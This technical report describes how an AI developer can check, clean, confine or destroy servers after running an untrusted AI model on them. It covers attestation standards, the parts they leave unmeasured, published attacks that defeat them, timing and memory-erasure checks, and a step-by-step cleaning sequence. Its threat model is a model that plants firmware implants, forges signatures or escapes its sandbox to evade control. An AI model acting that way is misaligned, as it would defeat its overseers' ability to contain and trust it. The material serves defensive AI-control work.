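3. The checking machine verifies the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's public key up to a manufacturer's key that it already trusts.
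4. It compares the measurements with reference values for genuine firmware.

The nonce prevents an intruder from replaying a report that the server signed before the compromise. It shows only that the signature is recent, and as Birkholz and colleagues note, the measurements may be much older. A server that started in March and was attacked in May can sign a fresh report in June about the firmware it loaded in March. An operator should therefore power the server off completely and restart it before asking for a report.

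The certificates establish which manufacturer made the chip, but not that the report came from the server in question. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. An AI developer can record each device's public key on delivery and later accept only reports signed with the matching private key.

Their document, known as RFC 9334 or RATS, gives the participants standard names:

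| Role | Job | In an AI developer's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The used server, or one device inside it |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with its rules | A trusted machine that the security team runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The system that assigns jobs to servers |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's ability to produce reliable evidence | The chip's manufacturer |
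| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good values | The firmware's manufacturer |

In the passport method, a server keeps the verifier's result and presents it later. In the background-check method, the relying party forwards the server's evidence to the verifier whenever it has a decision to make. The passport method is risky after an untrusted model has used a server, because a result from before the run might still look valid. The developer should cancel old results when the run begins, or use the background-check method.

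### DICE, SPDM and Caliptra

RATS describes roles and messages but leaves the engineering to other standards. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) ties a device's keys to the firmware it started with. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, designed it partly for devices too small or cheap to have a TPM. When the device powers on, fixed code combines a secret unique to the chip with a hash of the first changeable firmware:

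seed = F(secret, H(firmware))

F is a one-way function, so nobody can compute the secret from the seed. The device then blocks access to the secret until the next restart and derives its keys from the seed. Altered firmware produces a different seed, so it cannot recreate the genuine firmware's keys. An update also changes the seed, and therefore the keys. If an intruder steals keys from a flawed version, the manufacturer can fix the flaw and verifiers can stop accepting the old keys.

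SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is the shared protocol for these checks inside a server. It defines the messages one component uses to request another's certificates and signed measurements, so a BMC can use the same procedure with a GPU from one company and a network card from another. DMTF, another industry body, maintains SPDM.

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their processors, GPUs and other chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022. In a chip that uses it, Caliptra takes the first measurement and protects the identity keys. Outsiders can inspect the design, but they still have to trust that the manufactured chip matches it. According to Baker and colleagues, checking a scanned chip against its published design is an unsolved research problem.

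A server contains many devices that can each produce evidence. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the others and passes it on. In a server, the lead attester may well be the BMC. A compromised BMC could not forge a network card's signature, but it could leave the card out of the report. The verifier therefore needs its own list of the devices that should produce evidence, and should treat missing evidence from any of them as a failure.

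### Protect, detect and recover

Attestation tells an operator about altered firmware but does not remove it. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, also known as SP 800-193, set out three abilities that a device should have:

| Ability | What the device does | How an implant might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Accepts only authenticated updates and blocks every other way of writing to its firmware | Exploiting a flaw in the signature check |
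| Detect | Checks its firmware and important settings for unauthorised changes | Altering something the check does not cover |
| Recover | Restores firmware and settings from a protected copy | Controlling the code that performs the restoration |

Each ability depends on a root of trust, which may be the same component for all three. A device can have one ability without the others. For example, the controllers that iLOBleed infected could install updates but could not reliably recover.

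Remote attestation strengthens detection by having another machine check the firmware measurements. After recovery, a matching measurement is also better evidence that the firmware was rewritten successfully than the device's own success message. The protected copy used for recovery may be older than the version it replaces, so an operator may need to install security updates before reconnecting the server to a network.

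### How NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs attest

NVIDIA introduced GPU attestation with its Hopper generation for confidential computing, which aims to keep a customer's data secret even from the server's operator. Each GPU has a private key from the factory and a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA. A verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU uses SPDM to return a signed list of measurements along with the versions of its driver and VBIOS, or start-up firmware.

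The verifier can be a service that NVIDIA hosts or software that the operator runs. It checks the certificates, including whether NVIDIA has revoked any, and then checks the signature and the nonce. Next, it fetches NVIDIA's signed reference values for that driver and VBIOS and compares them with the measurements.

A GPU's attestation report covers the GPU's own firmware and security settings. It does not cover the AI model, other programs running on the GPU, or the BMC, drives and PCIe switches. A server with eight GPUs needs eight reports, plus others for the remaining devices.

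The VBIOS measurement matters most to someone looking for an implant, because the VBIOS stays in flash when the operating system and driver are reinstalled. The reinstall does replace much of the GPU's management code, which the driver package supplies at each start.

Protecting data on a GPU also depends on the main processor. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending frontier models against the most capable states, calls for every accelerator to have its own root of trust and to be able to deny the host access to its memory. It notes that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs still rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the processor. A TEE is a protected area whose contents even the machine's administrator should not be able to read. An operator relying on these features therefore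 has to check the processor as well as the GPU.

### Parts that nobody measures

An attestation report that matches the expected values gives no information about the parts it leaves out. Examples are the BMC, which Bolted's checks don't cover, and the 30 parts of the DGX B300 for which there is no evidence of signed measurements.

These gaps limit how much reassurance attestation can give. If, for example, a fifth of possible implants would be in unmeasured parts, passing a perfect check of everything else would lower a 1% chance of an implant only to about 0.2%. Repeating the check would not lower it further.

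MOLE, a published attack on Arm's Mali GPUs, replaces the GPU's control firmware. Hasan explains that the designers of protected computing on these GPUs concentrated on isolating memory and assumed that this firmware was genuine. But the firmware helps manage the isolation, so an attacker who replaced it could get past protections that were otherwise working. The attack needs control of the kernel but no physical access. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, by contrast, measure their own firmware.

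A verifier should list each unmeasured part instead of giving the whole server a single passing result. The operator can then decide whether to reflash those parts, replace them or accept the risk.

### Changes after start-up

Measured boot records what a device loaded, so the register does not change if an intruder later exploits a flaw in firmware that is already running. An intruder who used the 2026 flaw in NVIDIA's ConnectX cards might go unnoticed, because the card would still report the genuine firmware it started with.

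Confidential computing has had the same problem. AMD's SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine from the hypervisor and provides a signed measurement of it at launch. In 2023, researchers published CacheWarp, an attack that let a malicious hypervisor interfere with the virtual machine's memory after that measurement. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp as the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. AMD released an update for the affected third-generation server processors.

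There can also be a gap between when a device checks its firmware and when it runs it. In Hasan's emulated defence for Mali GPUs, locking the firmware's memory during the check blocked later attempts to overwrite it. Nothing closes the gap completely for a remote verifier. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a device's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence, so the verifier has to decide how old the evidence can be.

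Changes made only in working memory disappear when the power goes off, unless saved settings restore them, as the unsigned configuration files on some BMCs can. NIST's guidelines cover critical settings as well as code, but an operator needs to check whether a particular device's measurements include those settings.

### Genuine firmware with known flaws

Firmware can match its reference value and still be insecure. A server with the EDK II flaw that AI models found in 2026 could have passed every check for 18 years.

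Attackers have used genuine but outdated software to get past Secure Boot. In March 2023, ESET described BlackLotus, malware that did this on fully updated Windows 11 machines. It installed an old Windows boot program that had a known flaw but still carried a valid signature. Microsoft had fixed the program more than a year earlier but had not yet revoked the old copies. Measured boot would have recorded the old program's hash, so a verifier that no longer accepted that version could have detected the attack.

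BlackLotus kept its malicious code on the disk, where a full wipe would remove it. But it also added a key to the machine's start-up settings, and ESET advised victims to delete that key as well as reinstall Windows.

The remedy for old versions is to remove them from the verifier's list as soon as the manufacturer fixes a serious flaw. This is tedious because a fleet may contain hundreds of firmware versions, and the operator has to update the machines before removing their old versions from the list. The reports also need protection. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who reads one could learn which devices run weak firmware and plan an attack on them.

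### Missing and misleading reference values

A measurement is useless without a reference value to compare it with, and RATS does not define how manufacturers should supply these values. The subject was outside the working group's scope when it wrote the architecture, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, a list of the internet standards body's unfinished documents. One of the drafts now adds that detail. Meanwhile, an operator with devices from ten manufacturers may have to obtain reference values in several ways, and some devices may have none.

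There seems to be no published case in which wrong reference values let an implant pass. The documented problem is false alarms. For example, Hopper GPUs could fail attestation after a legitimate memory repair. If each of 32 devices in a server had a 0.5% chance of a false mismatch, about 15% of servers would fail falsely. A fleet of 1,000 such servers would need about 150 investigations, and staff who had seen a hundred harmless mismatches might dismiss one caused by an implant.

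An operator can create its own reference values by measuring a server's firmware, but only before the untrusted model uses the server. If it measures the server afterwards, it may record an implant's measurement as the reference value for genuine firmware. Even a match with an early baseline shows only that the measured firmware has not changed since the baseline was taken. The operator still needs the manufacturer's values to establish that the firmware was genuine when the server arrived.

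### A compromised root of trust

If an intruder controls the component that takes or signs the measurements, attestation can produce a false result even when every other step works correctly. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash function to check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out some of its instructions. This let an administrator on the host load altered microcode, even on a machine that used SEV-SNP. Google warned that the flaw could undermine protected virtual machines and a form of measured boot that relies on the processor.

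The attack did not need physical access, and a model with administrator rights on a physical server would have had enough control to carry it out. AMD released corrected microcode. On some processors it also updated the SEV firmware, so customers could confirm through attestation that the fix was in place.

A processor loses its microcode updates when the power goes off, so altered microcode would return only if the boot firmware or the operating system loaded it again. An operator can remove it by installing fixed boot firmware and a clean operating system and then cutting the power, provided the boot firmware itself is sound.

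Petrie and Aarne mention physical attacks on Secure Boot, including briefly disturbing a chip's voltage, which can make an unprotected device accept firmware with an invalid signature. Software alone could not carry out the published version of this attack.

### Stolen keys and physical attacks

Anyone with a copy of an attestation key can sign any report they like. The verifier will see a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the expected measurements.

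In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeats attestation. They took attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers that had trusted status, using an added device to observe traffic between the processor and its DDR5 memory (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). The equipment cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. With a stolen key, they could forge attestation reports for any processor of the affected kind. They also broke protections on AMD's newest server processors.

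The team defeated NVIDIA GPU attestation without stealing a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer and ran their own work without any protection. A verifier that checks only whether the report comes from some genuine NVIDIA GPU would accept it. Recording the identity of each GPU and processor in advance would make the substitution much harder.

TEE.fail came weeks after two similar attacks on older DDR4 memory, Battering RAM and WireTap (The Hacker News, 2025). WireTap also extracted an attestation key. Battering RAM used an added device that behaved like ordinary memory during the start-up checks and interfered with memory later, so it is as much an example of changes after start-up as of stolen keys.

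All three attacks require someone to fit hardware inside the server. SecurityWeek lists physical access as a requirement of TEE.fail, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must have compromised the kernel. An untrusted model might compromise the kernel, but it would need a human accomplice to fit the hardware. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the protections they promise. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update.

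The attacks worry customers who use confidential computing because they do not trust the server's owner. An AI developer checking its own hardware is the owner, so it can guard the room and inspect the machine. The risk is greater if it rents servers in a building someone else controls. The published TEE.fail attack took keys that pass through the server's main memory. A separate TPM keeps its keys inside its own chip, so the attack does not show that an intruder could steal the TPM's keys.

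But software has stolen keys from TPMs. In *TPM-FAIL*, published in 2019, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues recovered private signing keys by measuring how long two widely used TPMs took to sign. One was Intel's, which runs as firmware, and the other was a separate chip from STMicroelectronics that had passed a formal security certification. Both companies issued fixes. If a server with a vulnerable TPM ran an untrusted model, it may need new keys as well as new firmware, because an update doesn't protect a key that has already been copied.

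The published attacks differ in whether a model could carry them out by itself and in what would remain after the operator installed a clean system and cut the power:

| Attack | Possible with software alone? | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| MOLE | Yes | Nothing, if the reinstall replaces the firmware file |
| CacheWarp | Yes | Nothing from the attack itself |
| BlackLotus | Yes | An added key in the start-up settings |
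| AMD microcode flaw | Yes | Nothing, unless altered boot firmware reloads the microcode |
| TPM-FAIL | Yes | A stolen key that still works |
| Voltage disturbance | No | Altered firmware |
| TEE.fail and WireTap | No | A stolen key that still works |
| Battering RAM | No | The added device, until someone removes it |

### When the signatures are in doubt

Nearly every check described here depends on digital signatures. The device verifies a signature before it accepts new firmware, the manufacturer signs certificates and often reference values, and the device signs its report. Extending a register is an exception because it needs only a hash function.

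On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software patch can't fix them. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, starting with critical systems.

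The companies do not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Neither they nor the US government has explained whether the affected standards are weaker than expected or completely broken (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The joint statement does not mention firmware or attestation. An operator therefore cannot tell whether the signatures on its own devices are affected.

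On 2 December, the US National Security Agency warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime, and that some equipment may need replacing (NSA, 2026). Manufacturers often fix the public key that checks these signatures, or a hash of it, permanently in the chip so that intruders cannot change it. If someone broke the signature method and forged a signature, the device would accept altered firmware as genuine, and the owner might have no way to install a better method.

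*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026) reports that the agency's advisory tells operators to list where they use cryptography, update what they can and deal with the systems they cannot upgrade. Shachar Hirshberg, whose company Artemis sells security products, told Hale that 95% of the certificates it sees at its customers use RSA-2048, an older method, and that none are post-quantum. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, but no such rule applies to AI developers' existing servers.

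The replacements are also open to question. In separate work, Anthropic weakened the mathematical case for two of the post-quantum standards, including ML-DSA, which is for signatures. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic found no practical break but is somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. The NSA has also approved two methods for signing firmware, LMS and XMSS, whose security rests on hash functions instead of the mathematics behind ML-DSA. A buyer of new servers could reasonably ask for one of these.

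Because there is no immediate threat, most organisations have good reason to keep using attestation while they plan the change. A developer testing an unreleased model has more cause for concern, because such models helped to find the weaknesses. A model that controlled a server might be one of the few systems able to attack the signatures used to check that server. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their internal models from helping to develop such attacks, and there is no public evidence that any model has forged a firmware signature. Still, such a developer should not rely on a signed report alone, especially when it can read a flash chip directly and compare the contents with a trusted copy.

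## Checking a device without trusting its own report

Both a signed attestation report and the success message after a firmware update come from the device under suspicion, and iLOBleed faked the success message. To avoid relying on either, an operator can read the device's memory with separate equipment. If that is impossible, the operator can give the device a task that it could not complete correctly and on time while also hiding code.

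### Reading a flash chip from outside

A technician can unplug the server, connect a reader to the pins of the flash chip that holds the boot firmware or the BMC's firmware, and copy out the contents. The server needs to be unplugged because a BMC on standby power could still be using the chip. The simplest flash chips contain no processor and return the bytes at the address the reader requests, so an implant stored there cannot run and falsify the copy.

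If the copy matches a trusted one, the operator knows what the chip held when the copy was made, without relying on a key, a signature or any code on the server. In practice the whole chip rarely matches the manufacturer's file, because it also stores settings, serial numbers and logs that differ between servers. The operator has to check those areas separately. This is far easier with a copy taken from the same chip before the untrusted model ran, because the operator then has to explain only the differences.

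An outside reader misses three kinds of storage:

- **Memory inside other chips.** Some controllers keep code in the same package as their processor, with no pins for a reader to use. Some BMCs store firmware on eMMC, a type of storage chip with its own controller and firmware, so reading it means trusting that controller.
- **One-time fuses.** These are tiny elements in a chip that someone can set once and never reset. They hold things like key hashes and minimum firmware versions. Software with enough rights can set some of them, and reflashing does not undo the change.
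- **Undocumented storage.** A chip may have spare or test memory that its maker never described to customers.

### Timing a checksum

When nobody can read the memory directly, the device has to take part in the check. In 2004 Seshadri and colleagues published SWATT, a method for small embedded devices. A trusted machine sends the device a random number, which the device uses to read its own memory in an unpredictable order and compute a checksum of the contents. To get the right checksum, an implant must intercept each read and supply the original value wherever it has changed the memory. This takes extra instructions, which slow the check. If the unmodified program needs 20 clock cycles per read and the interception adds two, a check that should take 10 seconds takes 11.

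*Pioneer*, by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, applied the idea to an Intel server processor in 2005. Its checksum covers only the checking program itself. If the right answer arrives on time, the operator trusts that program to hash the rest of the software. A detector built on Pioneer found every publicly known rootkit for the version of Linux they used.

To use Pioneer, the trusted machine must be given the processor's model, clock speed and memory delay. The server must have a single processor and be unable to contact any other computer during the check. Seshadri and colleagues also assume that the intruder has not put malicious firmware on network cards or disk controllers, so an operator cannot use Pioneer to find such firmware.

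Li, McCune and Perrig (2011) applied the method to those devices in *VIPER*. The server's main processor times each device as it computes a checksum, and they tested this on a Netgear network card. The main danger was that an infected card could forward the question to a faster computer and pass back its answer. VIPER therefore splits the check into very short exchanges. The card needed 827 nanoseconds to compute its part of an exchange, while sending a message to another computer and back over a gigabit cable takes at least 1,152. The 325-nanosecond difference was easy to detect because the measurements varied by only about 4 nanoseconds. Two ways of hiding altered code on the card itself each added more than 280 nanoseconds.

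A faster device in the same server could also help a slower one pass its check, so VIPER checks the fastest device first and keeps it busy until all the others have passed.

VIPER trusts the operating system on the main processor, which an operator can reinstall, and needs a correct copy of each device's firmware. Getting those copies was the larger obstacle. Li and colleagues could not get enough information from manufacturers to try checking a complete computer. They also used hardware several generations old, partly because newer machines have more background activity that disturbs the timing.

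Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) defeated SWATT and a related family of timing checks on ordinary commercial sensors, and argued that the flaws would be hard to fix. One of their general methods compressed the genuine code to make room for an implant. Two of Pioneer's designers, Perrig and van Doorn, published a refutation the next year. But Pioneer's and VIPER's designers both acknowledge that they cannot prove their checksum program is the fastest possible. An intruder that found a faster one could use the time saved to hide.

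The operator also has to allow for normal variation in timing. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) reports that earlier schemes tolerated delays of 0.2% to 2.6%. On a 1-gigahertz processor, a 1% allowance in a 10-second check leaves an intruder 100 million clock cycles. Hardware has since become less predictable. *Verifying the System State for the Absence of Malware on Commodity Platforms* (Li, 2015) found that existing timing methods for embedded devices did not cover newer hardware features.

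### Proofs of secure erasure

Perito and Tsudik (2010) took a different approach, called a proof of secure erasure, that does not depend on tight timing. The operator makes the device overwrite everything that could hold an implant, rather than looking for the implant.

Suppose the device has M bits of writable memory and an implant needs m of them. The trusted machine sends M random bits, waits until the device has received them all, and then has the device send them back. Random data can't be compressed, so an implant that occupies m bits leaves room for only M − m bits of the message, and the device must guess the rest.

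If a device has one megabyte of memory (M = 8,000,000 bits) and an implant occupies one kilobyte (m = 8,000 bits), the implant can store 7,992,000 bits of the message and has to guess the other 8,000. Its chance of success is 1 in 2^8000. Even an implant of 100 bits would succeed only about once in 10^30 attempts. No encoding can improve these odds, because M − m bits can hold only 2^(M−m) different values, while there are 2^M possible messages. At most one message in 2^m could therefore come back correctly.

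| Device | Bits of the message it can store | Bits it must guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 8,000,000 bits of memory | 8,000,000 | 0 | Passes |
| Same, with an 8,000-bit implant | 7,992,000 | 8,000 | Fails, except 1 time in 2^8000 |
| Same implant, plus 64,000 bits of undocumented memory | 8,000,000 | 0 | Passes |
| Same implant, and a helper elsewhere stores 8,000 bits | 7,992,000 | 0 | Passes, unless the delay is noticeable |

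Perito and Tsudik assume that the program that receives and returns the data is stored in a small read-only part of the device's memory, where no intruder could have changed it. After the device passes the check, the operator loads a known copy of its firmware into the erased memory.

The third row of the table shows the most serious weakness. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as filling all the memory the device can write to, so the operator has to know how much there is. The test can't establish this, because a correct answer shows only that the device has at least M bits. Sending a longer message doesn't reveal the total, because an infected device can fail to store the excess just as an honest one would. This is an obvious problem for drives. On NIST's example drive, a perfect proof over the 900 gigabytes that the user can address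 would leave 124 gigabytes untouched.

Outside help is easier to prevent. Over a gigabit link, 8,000 bits take 8 microseconds to arrive, a delay the operator might not notice. All the software-based protocols published up to 2019 therefore required the device to be isolated, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) has since proved three protocols secure even when the device has outside help. The protocols time a series of short exchanges so that a distant helper answers too late. An operator can also unplug the network cables. Both measures are harder to use against a helper in the same server, such as a network card storing data for the drive beside it.

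Sending enough data to fill the device's memory can be slow. A 2011 protocol by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs sends a short random number instead, and the device has to compute and store a much larger set of values from it. The protocol's security proof treats a hash function as perfectly random, so an operator worried about new weaknesses in cryptography has some reason to prefer sending the data in full.

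### Gligor and Woo's root of trust

Gligor and Woo combined timing with accounting for all of a device's memory. They solved the problem with SWATT and its successors by proving that their checking program is the best possible. The check needs no secret keys, no TPM and no assumption about how much computing power the intruder has, so it would still work if someone broke all the cryptography in current use.

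The trusted machine first has every device fill its memory and registers with chosen contents. It then sends random numbers that select one calculation from an enormous family:

H(v) = (v₀ ⊕ s₀) + (v₁ ⊕ s₁)x + … + (v_d ⊕ s_d)x^d, keeping the remainder after division by p

Here v₀ to v_d are the words in the device's memory, x is a random number and p is a large prime. The values s₀ to s_d come from k other random numbers, and ⊕ combines two words bit by bit. The device evaluates this polynomial by Horner's rule, which repeatedly multiplies by x and adds the next term. For example, it computes 3x² + 5x + 2 as (3x + 5)x + 2. Gligor and Woo proved that, on a detailed model of a real processor, only Horner's rule minimizes time and memory at once. An intruder has at most a 3/p chance of using less of either. The k random numbers also fill the processor's spare registers, leaving no room for anything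 else.

For a computer with c devices, the chance that an implant survives undetected is at most 9c/p. With 16 devices and 32-bit words, p is about 2.1 billion, so this limit is about 1 in 15 million. Running the check twice lowers it to about 1 in 200 trillion.

These odds apply only if several conditions hold:

- The operator has correct specifications for the chipset and every device controller.
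- The random numbers are truly random and come from outside the server.
- The trusted machine has a direct connection to each device that does not pass through another suspect device. The connection must be steady enough to reveal any contact with an outside helper.
- All the devices run the check at the same time and finish almost together. Otherwise a device that had not yet been checked could reinfect one that had.

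Gligor and Woo expected computers to have at most eight processor cores and eight controllers with rewritable firmware, but NVIDIA's DGX B300 has at least 66 updatable pieces of firmware. Their formula would still give an implant only about a 1 in 3.6 million chance of escaping detection among 66 devices. It would be much harder to time all the devices together and get full specifications from every manufacturer.

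They also left GPUs out, citing a 2015 report that malware on a GPU cannot survive a loss of power. A current data-centre GPU keeps its start-up firmware in flash memory, which retains its contents without power, so an operator would have to include GPUs.

Speed is another obstacle. On a small ARM board with 512 megabytes of memory, the calculation would take about 700 seconds. At that rate a terabyte would take about two weeks, although a server's processors are faster and could divide the work.

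In *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, Doku and Dinda (2025) built what they describe as the first working version of the method. They ask "Is this device still compromised?", which is also an operator's question after an untrusted model has used a machine. Their prototype restores an ARM development board to a saved state, then scans its 192 kilobytes of fast memory 500 times in about 10 seconds. To escape the scans, an implant would have to keep swapping itself out to slower memory, and a separate microcontroller measures the accumulated delay. The prototype could detect a single added instruction.

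The prototype needs a timing profile from a trusted board of the same type. Every device capable of direct memory access must also be trusted or verifiably switched off. On an AI server, those devices include the network cards, drives and GPUs, which are some of the parts most in doubt. Doku and Dinda have shown that the theory works on real hardware, but they used a much simpler machine than a GPU server.

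### Could this work on AI accelerators?

No proposal published in 2025 or 2026 seems to use a proof of secure erasure on an AI accelerator. The closest work is older and checks code instead of erasing memory. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) ran a Pioneer-style timing check on NVIDIA's A100 GPU. The checksum program occupies all of the GPU's processing units and as many registers as it can, so any extra code has to use slower memory. A register responds in about 4 clock cycles and the next level of memory in about 30.

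SAGE can show that a particular program is running unaltered on a GPU, even if an intruder controls the server's operating system. But the result is reliable only if the GPU's hardware and driver and the main processor's firmware are uncompromised. Ivanov and colleagues built SAGE without access to NVIDIA's documentation of the chip's instructions, so a vendor could probably build a better version.

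An erasure proof on a GPU's main memory would do little against a persistent compromise, because that memory empties anyway when the power goes off. The proof would be quick, since filling 80 gigabytes over a link that carries 25 gigabytes a second takes just over three seconds. It would be more useful on the flash memory that holds the GPU's start-up firmware and on any writable storage inside the chip. For that, NVIDIA would have to disclose how much storage there is and provide a small read-only program to run the exchange.

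Researchers working on international AI agreements have mostly tried to avoid trusting the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, using passive optical splitters that both sides can observe. An AI developer could similarly monitor a suspect server's cables from outside. This could expose an implant that tried to communicate, but it would not otherwise reveal whether the server had one.

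### What can and cannot be verified

The table assumes that the operator owns the server and can open it.

| What the operator wants to know | What it takes |
|---|---|
| **Verifiable now** | |
| What a simple boot or BMC flash chip contains | An outside reader and a trusted copy |
| Whether an open-source firmware image matches its source code | A build process that gives identical results each time |
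| **Verifiable if vendors cooperate** | |
| What firmware is stored inside a network card, drive controller or CPLD | A way to read it that does not use the rewritable firmware, plus reference values |
| Whether a device has erased all its documented memory | A full memory map and a read-only program for the exchange |
| Whether a device's one-time fuses are as they should be | A way to read them and a list of expected values |
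| Whether a device passes a timing check | Exact specifications and a fixed clock speed |
| **Not verifiable at present** | |
| Whether a chip has writable memory that nobody has documented | No known test |
| Whether a manufactured chip matches its design | No reliable method |
| Whether an implant was present earlier and erased itself | No check of the current contents can show this |

The middle group depends on the vendor being honest and competent as well as cooperative. A memory map that omits a few kilobytes would make an erasure proof worthless without anyone noticing.

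Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture why some doubts of this kind are so hard to remove. A compiler turns source code into a form the processor can run, and people normally use an existing compiler to build the next version. Thompson described a compiler altered in two ways. It added a backdoor whenever it compiled the system's login program, and it copied both alterations into any new compiler it built. Its author could then delete every trace of them from the source code, so that anyone reading it would find nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the altered one would still contain both alterations. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write themselves, and warned that such tampering becomes harder to detect at lower levels of the machine.

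In the 2000s, David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the final result is bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler, then the suspect compiler contains only what its source code describes. The method fails if both compilers contain the same trick, but an intruder would have to corrupt two independent products in compatible ways. Someone still has to read the source code to check that it is harmless.

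Wheeler's method could help with open-source firmware, because an operator can build the image with two independent sets of tools and compare the results. An outside flash reader might have been tampered with too, so comparing its output with that of a second reader from another manufacturer would be a cheap precaution.

The method works because anyone can copy a compiler off the suspect machine and rebuild it elsewhere. The storage inside a particular chip, however, is usually accessible only through that chip. If its circuits hide a few kilobytes, any attempt to read them goes through the same circuits, so there is no independent reading to compare. Taking the chip apart would provide one, but this destroys the chip and leaves the unsolved problem of matching a scanned chip to its design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique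 gives enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary.

An AI developer can set most of those hardware attacks aside, because a model that ran on a finished server could not have changed the server's circuits or read-only memory. It could only have used writable storage that was already there, so after a thorough check, the remaining doubt is about undocumented memory that the manufacturer left in the chip.

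## Steps for returning, confining or destroying exposed hardware

After running an untrusted model on a server, the operator can clean the server and return it to general use, keep it only for running untrusted models, or destroy it. No published standard seems to give a procedure for this, so the operator has to assemble one from the practices of incident responders, cloud providers and data-disposal specialists, and infer the rest.

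### A cleaning sequence

| Step | What the operator does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate | Disconnects the server from the data and management networks | Established practice |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Copies working memory and logs, then the flash chips once the power is off | Established for memory and logs, inference for routine flash copies |
| 3. Revoke credentials | Cancels every key, password and token that the server held or could reach | Established practice |
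| 4. Cut power | Disconnects every power supply | Established at some clouds |
| 5. Restore firmware | Rewrites each device from a trusted station | Established at some clouds for the main board, inference for every device |
| 6. Attest | Compares signed measurements with reference values | Established at the largest clouds |
| 7. Rebuild software | Installs a clean operating system | Established practice |
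| 8. Observe | Runs the server on a restricted network and watches its traffic | Inference |
| 9. Decide on reuse | Returns, confines or destroys the server | Inference |

The trusted station in step 5 is a computer that has never been connected to an exposed server. It holds firmware images that the operator collected and checked before the run.

If there are signs that the model escaped its sandbox, the operator should isolate the server but leave it switched on for a while, because working memory may hold the only trace of what the model did and is lost when the power goes off. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a system for confining hostile AI models that follows the same order. At its "severed" level, the model loses all its connections, but its processors stay on so that separate, trusted processors can examine its memory. The operator cuts the power and unplugs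 the cables only at the next level. The design needs special processors, so an ordinary server can't copy it exactly. Leaving an ordinary server on also gives an implant time to erase itself. After a routine run with no sign of an escape, cutting the power at once is simpler.

The operator should copy the contents of the flash chips before rewriting them, because rewriting destroys any evidence of tampering. An operator who skips the copy may remove an implant without knowing it was there, and so have no reason to check the other servers the same model used.

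The operator should revoke credentials, including signing keys, without waiting for the earlier steps, because unplugging the server doesn't stop anyone from using a stolen key. The operator should do this from a different computer. The server should get its replacement credentials only at the end, because any implant still in the firmware would get them too.

Monitoring the server on a restricted network is the weakest check in the sequence. It can reveal an implant that tries to communicate, but it will miss one that stays silent throughout the monitoring period. For example, if an implant made contact once every 90 days, 14 days of monitoring would have about a 16% chance of catching it.

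*Guillotine* gives control of the system to seven administrators. Any three can tighten the restrictions on a model, but five must agree to relax them. For the last step, an operator could usefully adopt a similar rule that lets one engineer quarantine a server but requires several people to approve its return.

### The ordering problem

A component that is still compromised can interfere with the cleaning of the next one. Suppose that the BMC and the boot firmware both carry implants, and that each can rewrite the other:

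| What the operator does | BMC afterwards | Boot firmware afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reflashes the BMC, then restarts the server | Infected again by the boot firmware | Infected |
| Reflashes the boot firmware through the BMC | Infected | Infected again by the BMC |
| Cuts the power, rewrites both chips from outside, then restarts | Clean | Clean |

The operator should clean a component only when every other component that could write to it is already clean, switched off or removed. If the baseboard management controller (BMC) can alter the boot firmware but the boot firmware can't alter the BMC, the operator can clean the BMC first and then the boot firmware. If each can alter the other, the operator has to clean both before either one runs again.

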